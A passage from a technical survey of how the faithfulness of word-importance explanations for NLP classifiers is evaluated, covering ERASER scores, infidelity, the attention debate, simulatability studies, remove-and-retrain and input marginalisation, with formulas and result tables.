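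Failing a test that relies on one of these assumptions is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is unfaithful.

### ERASER: comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER*, a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), introduced the most influential scores of the period. It collects seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. The average input length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to 4,761 in reports of medical trials. The benchmark measures faithfulness separately from agreement with the human marks.

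For faithfulness it has two scores. Let $m(x)_j$ be the model's confidence in its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, let $r$ be the highlighted words, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so lower is better, despite the name. Either score is negative if the model's confidence is higher on the shortened text than on the original.

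For "superb, brilliant", also from the first section, the scores are:

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01 | 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01 |
| "superb" and "brilliant" | 0.96 − 0.50 = 0.46 | 0.96 − 0.96 = 0.00 |

An explanation that highlights only "superb" scores almost perfectly on sufficiency but very poorly on comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct, because the word alone is enough to produce the prediction, yet removing it barely changes the prediction.

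Highlighting the whole text always gives a sufficiency of zero, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of highlighted words. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues either keep as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The results below use the second approach, for a network that combines BERT with an LSTM. Agreement with people is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method gives higher scores to the words people marked.

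| Dataset and method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews, gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews, random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI, attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI, gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI, LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
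| e-SNLI, random scores | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, attention agreed most with human highlights and LIME agreed least of the three methods, but LIME scored best for faithfulness. This supports treating agreement with people and faithfulness as separate properties, since ranking the methods by human highlights would have put attention first. LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets and the best sufficiency on six. On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention were less sufficient than randomly chosen ones.

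LIME had an advantage, however, because it computes its word scores by deleting words, and the benchmark evaluates them the same way. Both of the benchmark's measures also rely on the assumption that a model's confidence is meaningful on a text with words removed. Critics soon disputed this assumption, and later researchers found other faults in the measures.

DeYoung and colleagues did not compute these scores for models that select words first and then predict from them, because they considered such models faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg said that this kind of claim needs testing. It can fail, for example, when the selector signals the answer with punctuation marks.

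### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the ranking of the words. They ignore the size of the scores, although a score of 0.4 seems to promise a bigger effect than a score of 0.1. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that tests the numbers themselves. It applies to any change in the input. For deleted words, let $R$ be a randomly chosen set of words to remove and $\phi_i$ the score of word $i$. Then

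$$\text{infidelity} = \text{average over } R \text{ of } \Bigl(\sum_{i \in R} \phi_i - \bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus R)\bigr]\Bigr)^2.$$

The sum is the fall in confidence that the scores predict, and the square brackets contain the fall that actually occurs. Lower is better.

The result depends on which deletions the tester chooses. In the "superb, brilliant" example, removing either word alone lowers the model's confidence by 0.01, while removing both lowers it by 0.46.

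| Score given to each word | Infidelity, one word removed at a time | Infidelity, all three deletions equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (leave-one-out) | 0.000 | 0.065 |
| 0.23 (Shapley value) | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 0.157 (best fit to all three) | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Leave-one-out is perfect in the first column and the worst of the three in the second. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on how the tester changes the input. Leave-one-out minimises infidelity if the tester removes single features, Shapley values minimise it if the tester weights the deletions by Shapley's rule, and plain gradients minimise it in the limit of tiny changes to one input number at a time. Low infidelity therefore shows that an explanation suits the chosen deletions, but that choice still needs justification.

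The last row of the table also shows that no pair of scores can get below 0.022 in the second column, because the effects of the two words aren't additive. The lowest possible infidelity therefore measures how badly the linearity assumption fails for a given text.

The same paper measures sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. This measure applies the prediction assumption directly. The paper points out that an explanation that is the same for every input has a perfect sensitivity of zero but contains no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend reducing sensitivity only moderately, by averaging the explanations of nearby inputs, and show that this can also reduce infidelity.

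Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that for any two of the scores infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, there is a model and an input for which the two scores rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They conclude that "faithful" is an incompletely specified requirement, and that whoever picks a score should justify it by what the explanation is for. For example, American lenders who refuse a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the form and purpose of that notice help determine what a faithful list of reasons would be. This seems right to me, but it doesn't help a developer who has no particular purpose in mind choose a score.

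### The dispute over attention

Many networks of the time contained an attention layer, which gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of the network's internal states. The weights are computed as part of every prediction, and developers often displayed them as a heatmap to explain it. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights do explain predictions.

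They first compared attention with leave-one-out and gradient scores on text classification, question answering and SNLI. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two methods rank the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For bidirectional LSTMs, attention's average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. On the IMDB film reviews, the averages were about 0.37 and 0.30. Leave-one-out and gradients generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

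Agreement was much higher in a simpler network that handled each word separately before averaging (0.65 for gradients on IMDB). This suggests that agreement was lower in the LSTM because its internal state at the position of "waste" also contains information from the words around it. A high weight at that position therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on "waste". They found other weights that put most of it on "was" and left the output at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. For many texts in all the datasets, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with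 diabetes, where a few words settle the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the second experiment. A trained part of the network computes the attention weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each text. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the replacement weights. The existence of another explanation also does not make the first one false. For example, the program that stops at the first word of praise used "superb", even though it would have given the same answer from "brilliant".

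In their own tests, giving every word the same attention weight barely reduced the F1 score on two sets of news articles (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other). They dropped both datasets because swapping the weights can't reveal much about attention as an explanation if the network doesn't need attention.

Next they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while giving attention to different words. This worked, although the attention weights could not move as far as they had when set by hand. On IMDB, one such network had clearly different attention from the original and an F1 score of 0.906, compared with the original's 0.902.

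Finally, they tested whether the weights contain useful information by giving them to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
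| The network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention was a better guide than the alternative on three of the four tasks, so it is clearly not arbitrary. This is evidence that the weights identify words relevant to the task, but it doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. A list of relevant words from a dictionary might pass the same test. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves wrote that their results should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

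The correlations are weaker evidence against attention than they may appear. Low agreement between two methods doesn't show which is wrong, or whether either is, as the differing scores for "not bad" illustrate. Jain and Wallace said that leave-one-out and gradients are not ground truth, and that many irrelevant words in a text could lower τ by adding noise. *Order in the Court* (2021), which calls this kind of comparison "agreement as evaluation", extended it to a Transformer, the design behind BERT, and to newer methods.

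### Three tasks and three architectures

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, ran a broader comparison using three kinds of network (a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT) on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets. They tested LIME, sampled Shapley values, leave-one-out (called "occlusion" in the paper) and three methods based on gradients. Each gradient method came in two versions, which combined the values for a word's embedding into one score by taking either their average or their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares).

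To measure faithfulness, the team masked the top-scoring 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and recorded the network's performance at each step. The result is the area under this curve. Lower is better, since performance should collapse early if the top-scoring words are the important ones. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
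| Random scores | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Gradient × input, average | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |

Leave-one-out was barely better than random on e-SNLI and much worse on the film reviews. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since a long review usually contains several words of praise or blame. The film review results are the least certain, because the test set had only 199 reviews and the figures varied a lot between training runs.

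The two versions of gradient × input use the same slopes, but on e-SNLI one was the best method and the other was slightly worse than random. Results for "gradients" are therefore hard to interpret when a paper doesn't specify which version was used.

The ranking also conflicts with ERASER, where LIME beat gradients on e-SNLI (a comprehensiveness of 0.437 against 0.180). The two teams explained different networks. They also used different tests: DeYoung and colleagues removed up to 50% of the words and tracked the model's confidence in its own prediction, while Atanasova and colleagues masked up to 100% and tracked performance against the correct labels. Nobody has shown which difference reversed the order, so neither result supports a general claim that LIME or gradients are more faithful.

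The team measured four other properties as well:

- agreement with human highlights
- how well the scores predict the network's confidence
- whether copies of a network that process a text similarly get similar explanations
- whether texts that a network processes similarly get similar explanations

The last two properties improve on the prediction assumption by comparing activity inside the networks, so similar outputs alone don't count as similar reasoning. Gradient methods ranked first or second on the average of all five properties for every task and architecture. But that average includes agreement with people, so it mixes plausibility with faithfulness. LIME, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values were best at indicating the model's confidence, which is unsurprising because they are computed from changes in that confidence.

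### Can a reader predict the model?

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. An explanation passes a simulatability test if it improves those predictions. Researchers check the predictions against the model's actual output and don't ask participants whether the explanation looks good.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two versions of the test with 32 students who had taken computer science or statistics courses. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. Next, the student studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, each student saw an input and the model's prediction for it, and predicted the model's output for an edited version. They did this first without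 an explanation of the original prediction, then with one.

The design rules out several ways of predicting the model's output without understanding the model. Students never see explanations for the inputs they are tested on, so the explanations can't reveal the answer. The model is right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half, so guessing the true label doesn't help. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits change the prediction.

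The students tested LIME and four other methods. Anchor lists words whose presence makes the same prediction very likely. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. Prototype is a separate network that classifies a text by its closest match among a set of learned examples and shows that match. Composite combines the other four. The models classified either sentences from film reviews or table rows about people's incomes. The figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

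| Method | Film reviews | Income tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (±9.58) | +11.25 (±8.83) |
| Anchor | +1.71 (±9.43) | +5.01 (±8.58) |
| Prototype | +3.68 (±9.67) | +1.68 (±10.07) |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 (±13.25) | +5.27 (±10.08) |
| Composite | +3.80 (±11.09) | +0.33 (±10.30) |

Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on the tables. Only LIME on the tables gave a clear improvement. When the team pooled both kinds of data, Prototype also improved accuracy in the counterfactual test, by 9.53 points. The intervals are wide enough that LIME could still help moderately on text, but the study provides no evidence that it does.

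The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On film reviews they gave LIME the highest average rating, 4.78 out of 7, although it had hardly helped them. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. These results are good experimental support for Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using people's approval as evidence.

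One counterfactual pair shows how LIME could help a reader predict the model's output. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks". The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the other two words, so a reader could infer that the prediction would stay the same. People answered five of six questions correctly with LIME or Prototype, compared with three of six before seeing an explanation.

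The original in another pair was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the prediction changed from positive to negative. LIME had given all three original words weights below 0.04, which suggested that replacing them would make little difference. Only 7 of the 13 answers across all the methods were right.

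A deletion score would not have tested the change from "rich" to "vibrant", because computing it only involves removing or masking words according to a fixed rule. A simulatability test can include replacements and new texts, and it also tests whether a reader can draw the right conclusion from the explanation. An explanation can score very well on comprehensiveness and still not help a reader predict the effect of replacing a word.

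A failed simulatability test doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful. Some students said they had trouble remembering what they learned from the 16 examples, which they could not consult while predicting. A complete printout of a model's internal numbers would fail the test for a similar reason. Deletion scores don't depend on anyone's memory or prior knowledge, and a program can compute them for thousands of predictions. They also directly test whether the model's output for a particular text depends on the highlighted words.

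Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to measuring users' performance relies on an imaginary system that helps people only by signalling whether the model is right. The objection applies less to this design, because such a signal would not help the students in either test. In the forward test they get no explanation for the inputs they have to predict, and in the counterfactual test they already know whether the original prediction was right.

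Human tests are expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the people with language models. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four of these simulators predict a classifier's outputs using LIME scores, written rationales or descriptions of the concepts the classifier had learned. The explanations improved the predictions only slightly for three of the four. Given only the task description and class names, simulators already scored above 0.7 on several datasets, where always giving the correct label would score 0.5. They seemed to be solving the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

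Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" was meant to prevent this, but it allowed an "explanation" that merely named the predicted class to beat all the other concept explanations, because it revealed which label stood for which class. Poché and colleagues recommend that every test of this kind include such a baseline and a larger share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

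## The objection that deletion makes unfamiliar inputs, 2018–2022

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and most other deletion tests rely on the model's output for a text with parts deleted. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that when a model does worse after a deletion, the cause may be either the lost information or an input unlike those the model was trained on.

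Their evidence came from ResNet-50, a standard image network that labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When the team replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on pictures damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mainly because the damaged pictures were unfamiliar to it.

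Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, describe how deleting words could mislead someone explaining a text classifier. Suppose the classifier treats all ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would then lower its confidence in "positive", so even "a" would look important. Deleting a word from a negative sentence would leave the prediction unchanged, so even the words that make it negative would look unimportant.

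Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for one trained model, removing the words is clearly what caused the fall. They object to unfamiliar inputs for a different reason, which is that a model's response to them depends partly on arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed. Their reply about the cause is correct, but it doesn't justify using the size of the fall to measure what the words contributed to the intact sentence.

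The objection is still current. *AttributionLab* (2023) checked deletion tests against known answers in an artificial setting and found the tests unreliable when the damaged inputs were unlike the training data. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises the same concern about tests on large language models.

### Remove and retrain

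Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on inputs with parts removed before measuring its accuracy, so that these inputs would no longer be unfamiliar. They called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Train a model, and use the explanation method under test to score every feature of every training and test input. The features are pixels in a picture and words in a text.
2. In each input, replace the highest-scoring 10% of the features with a fixed neutral value.
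3. Train a new model from scratch on the damaged training set and measure its accuracy on the damaged test set.
4. Repeat the training from other random starting points and average the results.
5. Do the same for larger shares (30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in the paper).
6. Compare the results with those for randomly chosen features. A good explanation method should reduce accuracy more than chance does.

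The team first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}.$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is above zero, and $a$ is non-zero for only four features. The other terms are noise, and $\eta$ is the same noise in all 16 features, scaled by $d$. The team removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so this ranking would have scored well on an ordinary deletion test. When the team retrained the model, accuracy held steady until all twelve were gone.

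Hooker and colleagues took this as a success for ROAR, but the formula suggests that the trained model may have relied on the twelve "uninformative" features. A linear model can use them to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four. If the trained model did this, the quick fall in accuracy after their removal would correctly reflect its dependence on them. Retraining hides this dependence, because a new model can learn to cancel the noise with the four remaining features.

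On real photographs, three popular methods (plain gradients and two more elaborate gradient methods) did no better than random scores. Two other methods did far better than random. Both compute gradients on many noisy copies of the picture, then one averages the squares of those gradients and the other takes their variance.

### What a retrained model can show

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues built 540 damaged datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks. Step 1 also requires an explanation for every training example, whereas an ordinary deletion test needs explanations only for the test set.

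A more basic difficulty is that the test measures the accuracy of a new model, while the explanations describe the old one. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops well below the random baseline, the removed features were very probably informative to the original model too. This is plausible for a well-trained model but can be false for a bad one. For example, a sentiment classifier might rely on the word "the". A faithful explanation would highlight "the", but removing it would barely reduce a new classifier's accuracy. A program that highlighted words of praise and blame from a dictionary, without using the original classifier at all, would get a much better ROAR score.

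Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, proved that a heatmap's ROAR score can improve even when the heatmap loses all its information about the model. In their experiments, blurring a heatmap improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons on three image datasets, although blurring cannot add information about the model. One reason is that ROAR removes pixels in solid patches when the heatmap is blurred. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing half the pixels at random, but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. The effect may be smaller for text, because neighbouring words are harder to guess from one another than neighbouring pixels.

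ROAR can also underrate a good method. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in favourable reviews, and an explanation highlights it there but not in unfavourable ones. Once the tester removes "and" from the favourable reviews, any review that still contains it must be unfavourable, so the deletion creates a new clue to the label. Madsen, Meade and colleagues, who give this example in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), call the problem "class leakage".

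Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace a similar distortion to features with negative scores. These features can be highly informative, but ROAR leaves them in because it removes the highest-scoring features first. They propose keeping the top-scoring features instead and retraining only the network's last layer, which was about 100 times faster than full retraining. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top features, with full retraining, and found little difference between the methods' results.

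### Recomputing the scores for text

Redundancy is a particular problem for text. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier that relies on "great" may not use "liked", so a faithful explanation can give "liked" a low score. ROAR then masks "great" and perhaps "movie", but the retrained classifier can still learn from "liked", so accuracy stays high and the faithful explanation appears unfaithful.

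Their version, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the scores after every round. It masks the top 10% of the words, trains a new model on the masked texts, scores the remaining words with that model, and masks another 10%. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score, and the next round masks it too. The team used a mask token to keep the length of the text the same.

They summarised each experiment in one number. Let $p$ be the model's performance after masking the highest-scoring words, $b$ its performance after masking the same number of random words, and $b_{\text{end}}$ its performance with everything masked. Then

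$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{area between the curves } b \text{ and } p}{\text{area between the curve } b \text{ and the level } b_{\text{end}}}.$$

A method scores zero if it is no better than random and 100 if it destroys all the usable information at once. The team tested attention and three gradient methods on eight datasets. One of the gradient methods, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at 50 points between an all-zero input and the real one, so it takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient. The table shows three of the datasets. In bAbI-3, a set of artificial stories, each answer depends on three sentences.

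| Dataset and network | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| SST, LSTM | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SST, RoBERTa | | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-3, LSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| bAbI-3, RoBERTa | | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients was the best method for the LSTM on SST but the worst for the LSTM on SNLI. It was the best again for RoBERTa on SNLI. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so none of these methods can be recommended for general use. Attention did well on most datasets, contrary to much of the earlier criticism.

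On hospital notes about diabetes, which are long and repetitive, plain gradients beat the random baseline only when the scores were recomputed.

However, the models explained in the later rounds have been trained on heavily masked texts, which takes the test even further from the original model. Madsen and colleagues accept that they measure how well a method suits a type of network on a task, and that this doesn't establish whether explanations of a particular trained model are faithful. They also did not test leave-one-out or SHAP, because SHAP would have taken too long to compute repeatedly for a whole dataset. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applied the recursive procedure without retraining, using a model whose fine-tuning had included masked words.

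### Filling the gap with likely words

Another approach tries to avoid damaging the texts instead of adapting the model to damaged ones. Harbecke and Alt proposed replacing a word with others that would fit in its place, and Kim, Yi and colleagues proposed the same idea some months later in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020). Both teams generated the candidate replacements with BERT, which was pre-trained to guess hidden words.

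Let $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ be the probability that BERT gives to the word $w$ in the gap left by word $i$, and $f(y \mid x_{-i}, w)$ the classifier's confidence when $w$ fills the gap. The confidence "without" word $i$ is then a weighted average over the candidates:

$$\bar f_i = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(y \mid x_{-i}, w).$$

Harbecke and Alt take the difference $f(y \mid x) - \bar f_i$ as the score. Kim and colleagues, whose name for the method is input marginalisation, compare log-odds instead:

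$$\log_2 \frac{f(y \mid x)}{1 - f(y \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{\bar f_i}{1 - \bar f_i}.$$

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues saved time by ignoring any candidate with a probability below 0.00001.

One of their examples is "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier labelled positive with a confidence of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, a filler that makes texts equally long, lowered the confidence to 0.890. That drop gives a score of about 2.5 in log-odds, the same as a fall from 0.60 to 0.21, although a comma carries no information about the film. Replacing the comma with "not" lowered the confidence to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average and input marginalisation gives the comma a low score.

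The new scores can differ a lot from those obtained by deletion. Harbecke and Alt found an average correlation between the two of 0.60 on MultiNLI, 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.25 on CoLA, where a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. CoLA's training data contains ungrammatical sentences, so a sentence with a missing word should be less unfamiliar there. Since the correlation is still lowest on CoLA, unfamiliarity may not be the only source of disagreement.

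Another source is that deletion compares a word with no word at all, whereas replacement compares it with other words that might have stood there. RoBERTa correctly labelled "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative, but only replacement gave "forced" a high score. BERT's suggested replacements included "warm", "beautiful" and "perfect", and any of these made RoBERTa almost certain that the sentence was positive.

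Kim and colleagues also tested the methods numerically. They replaced the top-scoring words one at a time with words sampled from BERT, until they had replaced 20% of the words, and computed the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence (lower is better). Over 700 sentences from SST-2, the area was 0.4972 for input marginalisation, 0.5284 for scores computed with the padding token, and 0.5170 for scores computed with the token for unknown words. Harbecke and Alt made no such comparison, and wrote that there was no general way to evaluate explanations.

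### The ranking follows the test

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced Kim and colleagues' result and then disputed what it meant. They added a competitor that Kim and colleagues had omitted, ordinary leave-one-out, which deletes the word and closes the gap. They also ran the test in two versions, one that deletes the top-scoring words and one that replaces them with BERT's best guesses. The classifiers were fine-tuned copies of BERT, and lower is again better:

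| Task and version of the test | Leave-one-out | Input marginalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.4241 | 0.4732 |
| SST-2, words replaced by BERT | 0.5065 | 0.4922 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.2506 | 0.3912 |
| e-SNLI, words replaced by BERT | 0.3328 | 0.2816 |

Leave-one-out did better than input marginalisation whenever the test deleted words, and worse whenever the test replaced them. The same was true on SST-2 when the replacements came from RoBERTa.

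Suppose a classifier labels a review negative with a confidence of 0.90. Deleting "slow" lowers the confidence to 0.60 and deleting "dull" lowers it to 0.70, so leave-one-out ranks "slow" first. Input marginalisation fills the gap with likely words instead, which lowers the confidence to 0.80 for "slow" and 0.50 for "dull", so it ranks "dull" first. A test that deletes each method's top word will therefore favour leave-one-out, and a test that replaces it will favour input marginalisation, because each test repeats the favoured method's own calculation. Neither result shows which word the classifier relied on in the intact review.

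Using such a test to justify the method is circular. To accept the result, one must already believe that deletion (or replacement) is the right way to remove a word, which is where the two methods differ. Pham and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias.

For a more neutral comparison, they used ROAR, training the classifier five times for each result. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers retrained on SST-2 with the top-scoring words deleted. Accuracy on the complete texts was 92.62%.

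| Share of words deleted | Random scores | Leave-one-out | Input marginalisation | p-value for leave-one-out against marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.22 | 74.59 | 76.22 | 0.037 |
| 20% | 87.75 | 68.94 | 70.07 | 0.174 |
| 30% | 85.62 | 67.89 | 66.54 | 0.197 |

A second version of ROAR used BERT to replace the words instead. The two methods differed by at most 0.57 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant.

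Leave-one-out has the only significant win, at 10%. This is weak evidence that leave-one-out is better, because six independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about a quarter of the time. But the results undermine the claim that realistic replacements make single-word scores more faithful. Both methods find words that matter for the task, since both reduced accuracy far more than random scores did.

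Leave-one-out also agreed better with human highlights on all three datasets tested, with the largest gap on long passages (an F1 of 0.23 against 0.09), but this agreement is evidence only of plausibility.

### Predictable words get no credit

Pham and colleagues found a specific weakness in input marginalisation. The original word is usually among BERT's candidates, and when it fills its own gap, nothing changes. Suppose BERT gives the original word a probability of $q$, and let $m$ be the classifier's average confidence with the other candidates. Then

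$$f(y \mid x) - \bar f_i = f(y \mid x) - \bigl[q f(y \mid x) + (1-q)\,m\bigr] = (1-q)\,\bigl[f(y \mid x) - m\bigr].$$

The difference can never exceed $1-q$, however strongly the classifier depends on the word.

In one e-SNLI pair, people prepare "hot air balloons for takeoff" in the first sentence and cars for racing in the second, which makes the pair a contradiction. When "hot" is hidden, BERT gives it a probability of 0.9997, so its score, the difference in confidence, is at most 0.0003. "Air" and "balloons" are nearly as predictable. The team replaced the last layer of the classifier with random numbers three times, and the scores of all three words stayed close to zero. Scores that stay the same after such a large change to the classifier can't be informative about it.

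Such words are common. BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. In these cases its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86, which limits the difference in confidence to between 0.14 and 0.19. (The log-odds score can still be large if the classifier is very confident.)

The overall effect of randomising the last layer was smaller than in the balloon example. On SST-2, it changed the sign of 62% of the words' scores under input marginalisation, compared with 71% under leave-one-out.

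Harbecke and Alt describe their score as the value of the information that a word adds. By that measure, a score near zero for "hot" is reasonable, because the word adds almost no information to a sentence that already contains "air balloons". But the score will mislead someone who wants to know whether the classifier used "hot". Leaving the original word out of the average would not easily fix this. Pham and colleagues note that the remaining candidates are so improbable that using them would produce strange texts again.

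### Where realistic replacements help

Pham and colleagues suggest that realism made little difference to single-word scores because deleting one word does little damage. A single deletion lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 3.5 points on SST, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. This explanation is incomplete, because deletion scores are computed from confidence, which can change even when the label doesn't. Replacing the comma in the "great fun" sentence with padding left the label unchanged but still produced a substantial score.

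LIME deletes about half the words at a time, and the resulting texts lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points, so unfamiliar inputs are a more serious concern here. *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) proposes giving less weight to damaged inputs that look unlike the original dataset. Pham and colleagues instead had BERT fill each gap with the most likely word, and left the rest of LIME unchanged. The table shows the accuracy of retrained classifiers on SST-2 under the version of ROAR that deletes words, alongside the earlier results for leave-one-out.

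| Share of words deleted | LIME | LIME with BERT | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.51 | 73.99 | 74.59 |
| 20% | 75.30 | 72.22 | 68.94 |
| 30% | 77.45 | 70.82 | 67.89 |

LIME with BERT also did better than ordinary LIME in both versions of ROAR that replace words, though by only 0.09 points in one comparison. Its better result in the deletion version is the most convincing, because that version removes words the same way ordinary LIME does, so any bias from this match should have favoured ordinary LIME. Agreement with human highlights did not improve (F1 was 0.557 with BERT and 0.568 without), so a researcher who judged the two versions of LIME by plausibility would have missed the gain on ROAR.

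Even with BERT, LIME reduced accuracy less than plain leave-one-out did at 20% and 30%. At those levels on this dataset, choosing between LIME and leave-one-out made more difference than making LIME's inputs more realistic.

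## Training models to expect missing words, from 2021

The alternative to filling gaps with likely words is to leave them and train the model on texts with missing words, so that such texts resemble its training data. This approach trains one model once and then explains that same model, whereas ROAR trains a new model for every explanation method.

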